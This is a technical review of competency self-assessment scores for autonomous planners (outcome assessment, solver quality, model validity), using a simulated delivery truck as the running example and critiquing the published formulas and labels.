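The early work avoided these complications by assuming that the remaining factors were ideal. That assumption is reasonable in an experiment that isolates one factor, but it would be misleading in a competence report, because the dispatcher could not tell whether a factor had passed its test or had never been tested.

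### Combining the factors

The simplest report lists each factor separately, as Israelsen and colleagues did with outcome assessment and solver quality. This format preserves the most information, but the dispatcher has to read up to five numbers and know which depend on which. Israelsen and Ahmed suggest that a single total could serve as a quick signal, with the separate factors available to anyone who wants more detail. How to calculate the total is still an open question.

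An average can hide a serious fault. Suppose two trucks report their factors on a common scale from −1 to +1:

| Factor | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Model validity | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Solver quality | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Outcome assessment | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Past performance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Minimum | −0.8 | 0.4 |

Both trucks average 0.4, but truck A's model fits the world badly. Its high scores for solver quality and outcome assessment come from that model, so they deserve little trust, yet they raise its average to match truck B's. Giving model validity more weight would help here, but any fixed set of weights still lets high scores on other factors offset a failed model.

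Taking the minimum of the factors, another option Israelsen and colleagues mention, reveals truck A's problem. But a new truck with a past performance of 0 could then never score above 0 overall, so a dispatcher who required a positive score would never let it make its first run. The lowest factor can also be the wrong one to blame. With the unconverged policy, outcome assessment was already at −1, the lowest possible score, so a report of the lowest factor would have identified the outcomes as the problem even though the planner was at fault.

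Both methods also need the factors to share a scale, but the published formulas use different ones. Outcome assessment runs from −1 to +1, while solver quality runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the planner matches its reference. A value of 0.5 is therefore good for outcome assessment but poor for solver quality.

Safety engineers have had similar trouble with single confidence figures. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Proponents had supported these methods with examples that gave plausible results, but Graydon and Holloway found cases where the same methods gave implausible ones. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to field a critical system. Their argument also applies to a fused self-confidence score, since a few plausible examples would not show how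 the score behaves when one factor fails.

A better summary would reflect which factors depend on which. The software could check intent alignment and model validity first, then solver quality, and give the predicted outcomes only if all three passed. Truck A's report would then read "model does not match observations; forecast unreliable", and the truck with the unconverged policy would report that its planner needed more time. Past performance could appear separately, with "no record" as a possible entry, so that a new truck would not look like a bad one. Someone would still have to set the pass mark for each factor, and there is not yet a general score for intent alignment to compare with a pass mark.

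## Computing confidence from the predicted spread of outcomes

Outcome assessment was the first of FaMSeC's five factors to get a formula. The software simulates the task many times, compares the results with the evaluator's standard, and expresses the comparison as a number, I_O, between −1 and +1.

### Why the expected value is not enough

The planner already has the expected total reward from the depot. Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons against reporting this number as a measure of confidence.

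An expected total reward hides the spread of outcomes. A total of 130 points could describe a truck that earns 130 on every run, or one that earns several hundred on most runs and loses its cargo on one in five. The size of the total also means little, because multiplying every reward by ten would make it ten times larger without changing the best policy. Engineers adjust the rewards until the truck behaves well, so the rewards are partly tuning settings and only roughly express what anyone wants. A standard for expected values would also need a minimum for every state, including the many that a given run never visits.

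Israelsen and colleagues therefore use a second scoring function, which they call a meta-utility, to compare the outcomes with the standard once the policy exists. The planner never has to optimise this function, so the evaluator can choose it freely.

Israelsen and colleagues started from cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose under uncertainty. According to the theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They also tend to overweight the probability of extreme results and underweight that of average ones. A score built on the full theory would need two curves for each user, one for gains and losses and one for probabilities, and these are hard to measure. The researchers instead used a simpler ratio from finance that compares an investment's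 likely gains above a target with its likely shortfalls below it.

### From simulated runs to a score

The software first simulates the run many times. It follows the policy, draws each chance event from the model and records one outcome, z, per run. For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues use the total reward without discounting, but z can be any number for which higher is better. The evaluator sets a threshold, z*, which is the lowest acceptable outcome. The software then computes two averages over all the runs:

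UPM = average of (z − z*), counting runs below z* as 0

LPM = average of (z* − z), counting runs above z* as 0

UPM, the upper partial moment, is the average surplus, and LPM, the lower partial moment, is the average shortfall.

In the earlier example of 100 simulated deliveries, 50 runs arrive in four steps, 30 in seven, and 20 end in capture. If each capture comes after three steps, the totals per run are 600, 300 and −1,300 points. With z* = 0, the average surplus is 0.5 × 600 + 0.3 × 300 = 390 and the average shortfall is 0.2 × 1,300 = 260, so UPM/LPM is 1.5.

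This ratio runs from 0, when no run exceeds the threshold, to infinity, when no run falls short. An operator would find that scale awkward, so the last step applies a logistic curve to the ratio's logarithm:

I_O = 2/(1 + e^(−log(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM)

The truck's score is (390 − 260)/(390 + 260) = 0.2. A score of 0 means that the average surplus and the average shortfall are equal. Israelsen and colleagues also allow both moments to be raised to a power, k, which sets the steepness of the score. With k = 2, the same truck scores 0.38. Changing k never changes the sign of a score or the order of two scores, but it can change a truck's verbal label.

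In one of their synthetic examples, an agent is equally likely to finish 25 points above the threshold or 5 below it. UPM is 12.5 and LPM is 2.5, so the ratio is 5 and I_O is 10/15, or about 0.67. A measure that only counted successes and failures would put this agent at the midpoint of the scale, but I_O is higher because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

The score uses only one of prospect theory's three findings, the reference point. It weights lost and gained points equally and does not adjust probabilities. If a dispatcher minded losses twice as much as gains, the delivery truck's shortfall would double to 520 and the truck's score would fall from 0.2 to −0.14.

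At the ends of the scale, the size of the margin has no effect. If every simulated run finishes above the threshold, LPM is zero and I_O is 1, whether the runs clear the threshold by one point or by a thousand. Israelsen and colleagues describe a score of 1 as certainty of vastly exceeding the standard, but the formula also gives 1 to a truck that always barely exceeds it. This weakens their case for preferring the score to a plain probability of success, since they argue that a high probability can come from barely acceptable outcomes.

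### Results for the delivery truck

Israelsen and colleagues simulated one delivery 10,000 times, using a policy solved exactly by value iteration. The totals formed two peaks, one for deliveries and one for captures, and their average lay between the peaks, where few runs ended. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the score was negative with z* = 0. Since the policy was already optimal, they attribute the low score to the roads and the starting positions.

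They also compared three road networks, with 1,000 simulated runs on each, and found that I_O rose as the task became easier, even though the truck's rewards and planning method stayed the same. On the first network, the truck could not reach its destination without capture, and the score was −1. The second had few paths to the goal, so success depended on where the gang happened to go, and the score was higher but still negative. The third had several escape routes, and the score was positive.

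The total reward is a crude measure of outcome, though, because it mixes speed with safety. A truck that evades the gang for 15 steps and then delivers its doughnuts has a total of 1,000 − 1,500 = −500, which counts as a failure when z* is 0. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how well the truck can arrive quickly and gives little information about how well it can avoid the gang.

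In a broader check, they generated 500 random road networks and kept 341, leaving out those with too many roads to read easily and those where the truck started next to the gang or the goal. They simulated one delivery on each. Successful deliveries were more common where outcome assessment and solver quality were both high, though a few trucks with low scores succeeded by luck. They plotted the results only after settling the formulas, so they had not tuned the scores to fit them. Each result was a single draw from the same simulated distribution that had produced the score, so the check shows that the score is a sensible summary of the simulation but not that the simulation is right. Measures such as the Brier score could test stated probabilities against real runs, but I_O is not a probability.

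### What the sign of the score means

The formula has a simpler form that makes its behaviour easier to predict. Each run adds its distance from z* to the surplus if it finishes above the threshold and to the shortfall if it finishes below. Subtracting the shortfall from the surplus therefore gives the average of z − z*, which is the mean outcome minus the threshold. Adding them gives the average distance from the threshold in either direction. So

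I_O = (mean of z − z*)/(mean distance of z from z*)

For the delivery truck, the mean is 130 and the average distance from zero is 650, which again gives 0.2.

The score is positive exactly when the mean outcome is above the threshold. The spread of outcomes affects only how far the score is from zero. The mean therefore still decides whether the truck gets a positive or a negative report, even though it was supposed to be insufficient.

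This can surprise an operator who takes a positive score to mean that success is more likely than not. Suppose a successful run is worth 500 points and a capture −1,300. With z* = 0, the score is positive only if the truck succeeds on more than 72 per cent of its runs, so a truck that succeeds on 70 per cent scores −0.05.

The same property is useful when z measures what the dispatcher cares about. In the earlier example, a lost truck cost three times what a delivery earned. If z is +1 for a delivery and −3 for a loss, and z* is 0, the score is positive exactly when the chance of success is above 75 per cent, the dispatcher's break-even point, so its sign gives the right decision. If z uses the truck's built-in rewards instead, the sign is a reliable guide only if those rewards match the dispatcher's costs.

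Israelsen and colleagues also say that a score should ideally rank policies in the same order as the planner's expected value, but their own score does not always do this. A policy that always earns 1 point has a mean of 1 and a score of 1, while one that earns 25 or loses 5 at even odds has a mean of 10 and a score of 0.67. The requirement is probably too strict, because a score that met it could never rank a safe policy above a risky one with a higher average.

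### Rare disasters and even bets

Dividing the average surplus by the average shortfall hides how often each occurs and how large it is when it does. Suppose truck A finishes 1 point above the threshold on 99 per cent of runs and 50 points below it on the other 1 per cent. Truck B finishes 1.98 points above on half its runs and 1 point below on the other half. Both have an average surplus of 0.99 and an average shortfall of 0.5, so both score 0.33. A dispatcher would want to know which truck they had, because A rarely fails but falls far short when it does, while B fails half the time by a small margin.

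Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest several remedies. One is to raise each distance from the threshold to a power before averaging. The standard score uses the power 1. With the power 0, every run above the threshold counts as 1, whatever its margin, and so does every run below it, so the ratio is simply the odds of success. With the power 2, large deviations count for much more. The choice of power separates the two trucks, but it also determines which of them looks better:

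| Power | Truck A: +1 at 99%, −50 at 1% | Truck B: +1.98 or −1 at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.92 | 0.59 |

Israelsen and colleagues recommend the power 0 when a task can only succeed or fail, or when the margin does not matter. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) used it for agents that forecast their own results with a learned model. Israelsen and colleagues call the power 0 version the Omega ratio, but in finance that name usually refers to the ratio with the power 1. Israelsen and colleagues consider powers of 2 and above too abstract for most users to interpret. That is a fair objection to reporting the raw moments, but the power 2 is the only one in the table that flags truck A's rare disaster.

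The evaluator can also set two thresholds, counting results above the higher one as gains and results below the lower one as losses. If gains start at 0 and losses at −10, truck B has no losses and scores 1, while truck A scores 0.42. Two thresholds suit a dispatcher who can tolerate small shortfalls but not large ones.

A third option is to calculate the score for a range of thresholds, as Acharya and colleagues did. For the delivery truck with 80 successful runs in 100, this "confidence profile" is:

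| Threshold z* | Steps allowed | Runs that meet the standard | I_O |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 15 | 80% | 0.66 |
| 0 | 10 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 200 | 8 | 80% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 5 | 50% | −0.79 |
| 700 | 3 | 0% | −1 |

The first three standards have the same success rate, but the score changes sign between the second and third. A higher threshold reduces the surplus of each successful run and increases the shortfall of each capture. A complete profile contains everything in the simulated distribution, since it crosses zero at the mean and its other values give the average distance from every threshold. However, the dispatcher would have to read a curve instead of a number and still decide which threshold mattered.

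None of these remedies helps if the rare disaster never appears in the simulation. In 100 runs, truck A has a 37 per cent chance of no failures, which would give a score of 1. It has the same chance of exactly one failure, which would give 0.33, and an 18 per cent chance of two, which would give about −0.01. Conlon and colleagues used 100 simulations per task in their 2022 experiment on robot reports. Even with 10,000 runs, truck A's score would typically fall between 0.24 and 0.43. A designer who expects rare and costly failures therefore needs many more runs than are needed to estimate a success rate, or should report the uncertainty in the score.

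### Ranked outcomes

People find it easier to rank the possible results of a delivery from worst to best, and name the worst one they would accept, than to think about them in points. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) call this approach generalized outcome assessment (GOA). In *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they applied it to a simulated surveillance aircraft, alongside the reward-based score. The outcome can be, for instance, the number of packages delivered or the number of craters a rover hits, with fewer craters ranking higher.

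GOA gives each class of result a rank, z, and uses the probability of each rank, P(z):

UPM = sum of (z − z* + 1) × P(z) over the ranks at or above z*

LPM = sum of (z* − z) × P(z) over the ranks below z*

The extra 1 in the first line gives credit for exactly meeting the standard. Without it, a truck that always achieved the lowest acceptable result would have no surplus and no shortfall, so the ratio would be undefined.

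Suppose the dispatcher ranks four possible results of a run. The last two columns show how many ranks each result counts for or against the truck, first if a late delivery is acceptable and then if only an on-time delivery is.

| Rank | Result | Probability | z* = 3 | z* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gang catches the truck | 0.1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | The truck turns back with its cargo | 0.1 | −1 | −2 |
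| 3 | The truck delivers late | 0.3 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | The truck delivers on time | 0.5 | +2 | +1 |

If late deliveries are acceptable, UPM is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3 and LPM is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. The ratio is 4.33, which gives a score of 0.63 on the scale from −1 to +1. If the truck has to be on time, UPM falls to 0.5 and LPM rises to 0.8, so the ratio is 0.63 and the score is −0.23.

The dispatcher no longer has to decide how many points a lost truck is worth, but the ranks still imply a value. They put capture one step below turning back, just as they put a late delivery one step below a punctual one, and a dispatcher who owns the truck is unlikely to agree that the two gaps are equal. The score also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided into classes. If the dispatcher split "on time" into "on time" with probability 0.3 and "early" with probability 0.2, the first score would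 rise from 0.63 to 0.67, although nothing about the truck had changed. The ranking therefore needs as much care as the rewards did, and a designer should settle on the classes before comparing trucks or routes.

When outcomes can't be ranked on a single scale, the software can calculate a separate score for each kind, such as one for avoiding capture and another for arriving on time. This would also solve the problem of the truck that evades the gang for a long time, which would score well on the first and poorly on the second.

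The group now usually uses GOA for live reports. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, re-ran it during a task whenever observations differed from predictions. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* examines how much computation GOA needs on an uncrewed aircraft with several targets, and finds that its reports could capture changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the mission's main outcomes.

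### The printed formulas and their labels

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) uses a version of GOA that runs from 0 to 1 and translates it into five labels. The robot reports "very bad confidence" below 0.25, "bad" from 0.25, "fair" from 0.4, "good" from 0.6 and "very good" from 0.75. But the printed formula cannot produce the two lowest labels. It applies the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), directly to the ratio UPM/LPM. Both moments are averages of non-negative quantities, so the ratio can never be below 0, although the paper gives its range as negative to positive infinity. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the lowest label the formula can produce is "fair".

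Applying the sigmoid to the logarithm of the ratio solves the problem, because the result simplifies to UPM/(UPM + LPM), which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. This also equals (I_O + 1)/2. The table compares the two versions on the four-class example, with a standard that no run meets.

| Standard | UPM/LPM | Formula as printed | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery acceptable | 4.33 | 0.99, very good | 0.81, very good |
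| Delivery must be on time | 0.63 | 0.65, good | 0.38, bad |
| No run meets the standard | 0 | 0.50, fair | 0, very bad |

The formula that Conlon and colleagues printed for their 2022 experiment has the same defect for different reasons. It averages the rewards on each side of the threshold without subtracting the threshold. Because the threshold in that experiment was 0, the lower average contains only negative rewards, and the ratio is never positive. The formula also omits the minus sign in the exponent. These two departures partly cancel, so better prospects still give higher scores, but on a scale from −1 to +1 the score never falls below 0. A robot certain to fall into a crater would score 0 and report "fair" confidence.

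These are probably slips in the printed formulas, since the 2024 article also states that the score should approach 0 when the predictions fall below the threshold. Israelsen and Ahmed's 2022 summary gives a score of −1 for the road network where capture was certain, which a logistic curve applied to the raw ratio could not produce. Yet that summary, like the 2018 paper on the VIP escort, mentions only a logistic transformation of the ratio. The 2023 paper on reassessment during a task describes GOA in words without a formula. Only the long article by Israelsen and colleagues prints the logarithm. A robot programmed with either of the faulty formulas could never warn its operator of bad prospects.

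Even with the right formula, the labels can mislead. The agent that gains 25 or loses 5 at even odds has an I_O of 0.67. That counts as "good" in the 2022 experiment, where "very good" starts at 0.75. On the 2024 scale, the same prospect scores 0.83, well inside "very good". Participants in the 2022 experiment were also told that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. This agent has that chance, so the label "good" would lead anyone who relied on the description to overestimate how often it succeeds.

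## Judging a planner when the best plan is unknown

Solver quality, the other FaMSeC factor with a working formula, measures how good the truck's planner is, so that a dispatcher can tell a poor plan from dangerous roads. The truck uses an approximate policy because it can't compute the optimal one for its task, which rules out the natural test of comparing the two.

Israelsen and colleagues instead use a second planner, which they call the trusted solver, as the reference. It is usually better but slower than the planner on the truck, which they call the candidate solver. Their score has to reflect how well the candidate handles the task at hand, work across different kinds of planner, and extend to tasks that neither planner has attempted.

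### What two planners have in common

One way to compare two planners is to check whether they assign the same value to each state. This fails when the planners compute values for different sets of states. Value iteration covers every state, while Monte Carlo tree search covers only those that its simulations reach from the truck's current position. On a map with 10,000 joint positions of truck and gang, the search might have values for a few hundred, so most states could not be compared.

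Another way is to compare coverage, the share of states and actions that each policy deals with, but coverage is a poor guide to quality. If value iteration stops too early, its policy still covers every state but may choose badly in most of them, while a well-tuned tree search may choose well in all the states that matter despite covering few.

Every run of a policy has a total reward, so the software can simulate both planners on the same task and compare the distributions of total reward, whatever method each planner uses. The drawback is computing time, because a tree search plans again at every junction. Simulating 100 runs of ten steps each requires 1,000 searches.

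### The trusted solver and its surrogate

The trusted solver is too slow to run before each delivery, so engineers run it in advance on many generated delivery tasks and record the rewards. They then train a surrogate model to predict the mean and spread of the trusted solver's rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions. Before a real delivery, the truck's software runs the surrogate on that task's features, simulates its own planner on the same task, and compares the simulated rewards with the predicted ones.

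The method borrows from empirical hardness models, which predict how long a program will take on a problem it has not yet tried. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) reviews more than a decade of this work. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponentially long in the worst case, but the same algorithms solve many practical examples in seconds. To build a model, researchers run a solver on a set of problems, describe each problem by its features, fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of the running time from those features, and test it on problems they held back.

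In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) defined 138 features for one kind of logic problem and used regression to predict how long a solver would take. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 2 on a varied set of problems and about 3.6 on a set chosen to be hard. Some of the most useful features came from short trial runs of simple solvers. They note that the same kind of regression can predict solution quality or the chance of success. It can also predict a whole distribution, which shows how uncertain the prediction is for a particular problem.

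Israelsen and colleagues adapted the idea in 2018 by predicting rewards instead of running times. Rewards on the delivery run are hard to predict because the same planner on the same roads may deliver the doughnuts one night and lose the truck the next.

### From two distributions to one score

The score treats both sets of rewards as Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, so it needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each planner. With T for the trusted solver and C for the candidate, it starts from the Hellinger distance H, a measure of how little two distributions overlap:

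H² = 1 − √(2σ_Tσ_C/(σ_T² + σ_C²)) × e^(−(μ_T − μ_C)²/(4(σ_T² + σ_C²)))

H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. H does not show which planner is better, so the score also includes the sign of μ_C − μ_T.

H also ignores whether the difference matters. The 2018 paper gives the example of two planners that average 1 and 2 points with almost no variation. Their rewards do not overlap, so H is 1, but the difference is trivial if rewards on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000. The score therefore includes a scale factor, f = |μ_C − μ_T|/(r_H − r_L), where r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards that the trusted solver gets across many tasks. The full calculation, in the version that fits the published results, is

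q = sign(μ_C − μ_T) × √f × H

I_S = 2/(1 + e^(−5q))

A score of 1 means the candidate performs as well as the trusted solver. A score near 0 means it is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better.

Suppose the trusted solver averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, the candidate averages 8 with the same standard deviation, and the reward range is 20. Then H² = 1 − e^(−0.125) = 0.118, so H = 0.343. The scale factor is 2/20 = 0.1, and its square root is 0.316. This gives q = −0.108 and a score of 0.74, which indicates that the candidate is somewhat worse than the trusted solver.

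The square root makes small differences count for more. If f were used instead of its square root, the candidate would score 0.91. Israelsen and colleagues chose the root because its results "make sense" and suggested user studies to find a better value.

Changing the candidate or the reward range in this example shows how the score behaves:

| Candidate's mean | Standard deviation | Reward range | I_S |
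|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 2 | 200 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 8 | 20 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 2 | 20 | 1.26 |
| 12 | 8 | 20 | 1.42 |

A single disastrous training task could widen the reward range from 20 to 200, and the same candidate would look almost as good as the reference. A dispatcher therefore cannot interpret a score of 0.74 without knowing the range used to calculate it.

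The treatment of variance is harder to defend. Israelsen and colleagues describe extra variance as a penalty, but it lowers the score only when the candidate's mean is below the reference mean. When the candidate's mean is higher, extra variance reduces the overlap and raises the score, from 1.26 to 1.42 in the table. When the means are equal, variance has no effect, so an erratic planner scores the same as a steady one.

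### Errors in the printed formula

The long article subtracts the candidate planner's mean from the trusted planner's, the reverse of the 2018 paper. A candidate that averages 8 points against the trusted planner's 10 would then score above 1. The published results give worse planners scores below 1, so the 2018 order must be correct. The 2018 formula also has an error: it keeps the sign in f and then takes the square root, which has no real value when the candidate is worse.

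Both papers also divide q by 5 where they should almost certainly multiply. As long as the gap between the means is no larger than the reward range, q lies between −1 and 1. The versions then compare as follows:

| Version | Score for the worked example | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted minus candidate, q/5 | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Candidate minus trusted, q/5 | 0.99 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Candidate minus trusted, 5q | 0.74 | 0.01 to 1.99 |

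The papers report a score of 0.667 for an invented example with a reward range of 5. The rewards in the example lie roughly between −0.2 and 0.2, so the means differ by at most about 0.4. Dividing by 5 could not then give a score below 0.97. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.667 if the means differ by about 0.1 and the distributions barely overlap. The 2018 paper also states that the score levels off at around q = ±1, which is true only of the version that multiplies by the reward range.

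In a smaller inconsistency, the long article calls the surrogate's second output a standard error, while the 2018 paper calls it a standard deviation, which is what the Hellinger formula needs. A standard error shrinks as the number of simulations grows. With 100 runs per planner, the standard deviations of 2 in the worked example would become standard errors of 0.2, and using those would lower the score from 0.74 to 0.34 with no change in either planner.

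### Search depth on two road networks

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on tree-search planners because they could vary a planner's quality by changing its settings. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes the usual form of the search, which repeatedly follows a path of actions, preferring those that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. It then estimates the value of the position it reaches and updates the averages along the path. An exploration constant sets how strongly the search favours seldom-tried actions. The depth, which the first two experiments varied, is the number of actions it looks ahead.

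The first road network had 13 junctions and the second had 45. On both, the truck earned 2,000 points for reaching its destination, lost 2,000 if the gang caught it, and lost 200 for each step. It went where the planner steered it 70 per cent of the time. The trusted solver looked 9 steps ahead on the small map and 25 on the large one.

| Depth, 13 junctions | Score | Depth, 45 junctions | Score |
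|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 13 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 19 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 22 | 0.91 |
| 9 (trusted) | 1.00 | 25 (trusted) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 28 | 1.08 |

On the small map, looking more than six steps ahead brought almost no benefit. Search depths of 7 and 10 matched the reference on that map but scored only 0.37 and 0.43 on the large one, even though the large-map search ran 1,000 simulations per decision instead of 100. A dispatcher who had seen the truck only in small towns would not know to expect this drop in performance. The two experiments also used different discount factors and exploration constants, so they do not isolate the effect of map size.

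The score of 0.83 for a depth of 1 on the large map is surprising because planners with depths from 4 to 19 all did worse. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the deeper planners lost points by waiting to avoid the gang, while the one-step planner did not look far enough ahead to do so. Nguyen and Ramanujan found a similar effect in artificial two-player games, where more search sometimes led to worse decisions, and they cite earlier reports of it in single-agent tasks. Their games have no penalty for waiting, so the findings do not confirm the explanation for the truck, but they do support measuring a planner's results instead of inferring its quality from its settings.

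In both experiments, the researchers ran the trusted solver directly on the map in question. The results therefore support the comparison between planners but do not test the surrogate. All the planners were versions of the same search, so the experiments did not compare different kinds of planner.

### Experiments with the surrogate

The researchers trained the surrogate on the same 341 random road networks they used to check their scores, then used it in two further experiments. They returned to the 13-junction map, with a trusted solver of depth 8 and candidates of depths 3 and 1, and varied the probability that the truck goes where the planner steers it. When that probability was 0.25, the depth-3 planner scored slightly above parity and the depth-1 planner moderately below it. At 0.75, the depth-3 planner scored slightly below parity and the depth-1 planner far below. This pattern is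 plausible because foresight should matter more when the truck usually goes where it is steered.

The last experiment also varied the exploration constant. The depth-1 planner did slightly better than the trusted solver at one combination of settings and moderately worse at another. The surrogate's predictions can help designers here because they showed that the trusted solver's rewards varied widely when the steering probability was below 0.9. Below 0.65, adjusting the exploration constant would probably do little, so Israelsen and colleagues suggest changing other settings or using another kind of planner.

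It is unclear exactly what the surrogate was predicting. The appendix to the long article describes training data from a trusted solver of depth 3, with a penalty of 200 points per step, but the experiments list a trusted solver of depth 8 and a penalty of 100. If the appendix describes the surrogate they used, the depth-3 candidate was compared with a prediction of how a depth-3 solver would perform under twice the penalty. Its near-parity scores would then be weak evidence that the method works. The appendix also gives the surrogate only two inputs, the number of junctions and the steering probability, so it cannot be the model that used the exploration constant. The researchers probably used more than one surrogate.

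### When the trusted solver is poor

A score of 1 means that the candidate is as good as the trusted solver, which may itself be bad. According to the 2018 paper, the trusted solver "may be optimal, or it may be abysmal", and it will probably do very badly on some unseen tasks. On the 45-junction map, the depth-28 planner beat the trusted solver. Swapping the roles of two planners turns a score of x into 2 − x if the reward range stays the same. If the depth-10 planner had been the trusted solver on that map, the depth-25 planner would have scored 1.57, which could look like exceptional ability but would only reflect a weak trusted solver.

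An upper limit on the optimal reward would avoid this problem. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell, 2017) uses such limits to decide which actions a search can ignore, and cites other work that uses them to estimate how far a policy is from the best. For the truck, the software would draw the random events behind the gang's movements in advance, find the best route given those events, and average the rewards over many draws. No real planner can do better on average, because it has to choose a route without that information. If the limit is 11 points and the candidate averages 8, the candidate is at most 3 points below the best possible average, whatever any reference planner achieves.

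The limit may be too high to be useful, since a truck that knows every future move of the gang will nearly always escape. Researchers can lower it by penalizing the imaginary planner for using its foreknowledge. The right penalty would lower the limit to exactly the optimal value, but calculating that penalty requires the optimal value function, which is the missing information that made a trusted solver necessary. An approximate penalty can still give a useful limit.

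### Tasks outside the surrogate's experience

The surrogate in the appendix has only two inputs, so it makes the same prediction whether the gang starts beside the delivery's destination or far away. But the truck's planner runs on the actual task. The comparison can therefore make a planner look bad when the task is just hard, an error that solver quality is supposed to prevent.

Suppose the trusted solver averages 200 points on maps of a certain size but would average −800 on tonight's map because of where the gang starts. With standard deviations of 800 and a reward range of 4,000, a truck that carried the trusted solver itself would score 0.52. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that starting positions and road layout probably matter, and that the surrogate's error was high. They argue that a rough prediction can be good enough because two planners' rewards often differ greatly. That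 may be true of the weakest planners, but a rough prediction would not distinguish the depth-5 planner from the depth-6 planner on the small map.

The training maps had between 8 and 35 junctions, so the 45-junction map was larger than any the surrogate had been trained on. Other prediction models have sometimes performed poorly on problems unlike those in their training data. *QAOA-Predictor* (2026) forecasts the results of a quantum optimisation algorithm. When the researchers left one of 12 problem classes out of training and tested the model on it, predictions were good for some classes, but mean errors were above 30 per cent for others. *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models* (2024) describes earlier work in which a method for choosing algorithms failed to transfer from one set of test problems to another, but it also cites findings that a model can transfer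 well when the two sets cover similar problems.

The truck's software could therefore check whether the new task resembles the training tasks before it reports a score. Better features would also help, such as the starting positions and the results of a few short trial searches, which were useful in the work on running times. Israelsen and colleagues recommend surrogates that report their own uncertainty, such as Gaussian processes. With one, the truck could report "no reliable comparison" for an unfamiliar map.

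### Two-peaked rewards

A single Gaussian cannot represent the separate peaks that deliveries and captures form in the truck's rewards. Take two planners under the usual rewards of −100 per step and ±1,000 at the end:

| Planner | Results | Mean | Standard deviation | Trucks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% deliver in 6 steps (400 points), 20% caught after 6 steps (−1,600) | 0 | 800 | 20% |
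| B | 50% deliver in 2 steps (800 points), 50% deliver in 18 steps (−800) | 0 | 800 | 0% |

If A is the trusted solver, B scores exactly 1, so the two planners are rated as equal even though A loses one truck in five and B never loses any. Using the full distributions instead of Gaussians would not change the score. The Hellinger distance would rise to 1 because no total appears in both distributions, but the means would still be equal.

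Israelsen and colleagues also allow the comparison to use an outcome other than total reward. Planner A avoids capture 80 per cent of the time and planner B 100 per cent, so B would score above parity if the software compared them on that outcome.

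## Checking whether the model fits the world

Outcome assessment and solver quality both use runs that the truck simulates in its own model, so neither can reveal that the model is wrong. Model validity, another of the five factors, compares the model with what happened on real runs.

Israelsen and colleagues treat this as a question of statistical fit. The truck logs its states, actions and rewards on every run, and the test measures how probable those logs are under the model. If the model and the logs define states, actions and rewards the same way, the test only has to cover the transition probabilities.

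Suppose the model gives the gang a 30 per cent chance of moving towards the truck at each step, and the gang does so on 12 of 20 logged steps. The model predicts about six such moves. If it were right, the chance of 12 or more would be 0.5 per cent, so the 30 per cent figure is probably wrong. In *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich describe an agent that makes this comparison during a long mission and reports a large discrepancy as a fault in its model. If the predicted and logged frequencies match but the agent keeps failing, they attribute the failures to its rewards, though a poor planner could produce the same pattern.

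The test needs a log, so the truck cannot run it before its first delivery on a new road network. Logs from other towns can show how well the model predicts the truck's own movements, but not how this town's gang behaves. For a first run, Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking the model for properties that safe planning requires, such as whether the truck can escape from certain places with some minimum probability. This check would catch a model too crude to plan with, but it would miss a wrong figure for the gang's speed, as any formal proof would.

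### The surprise index

The probability of a log is hard to interpret because every long log is improbable. If the most likely move at each step has a 70 per cent chance, a run of 20 such moves has a probability of only 0.08 per cent, even if no other sequence is more likely. The surprise index avoids this problem by comparing the log's probability with the probabilities of all other possible logs. In *An approximation of surprise index as a measure of confidence*, Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015) credit the idea to Habbema's 1976 work on medical diagnosis.

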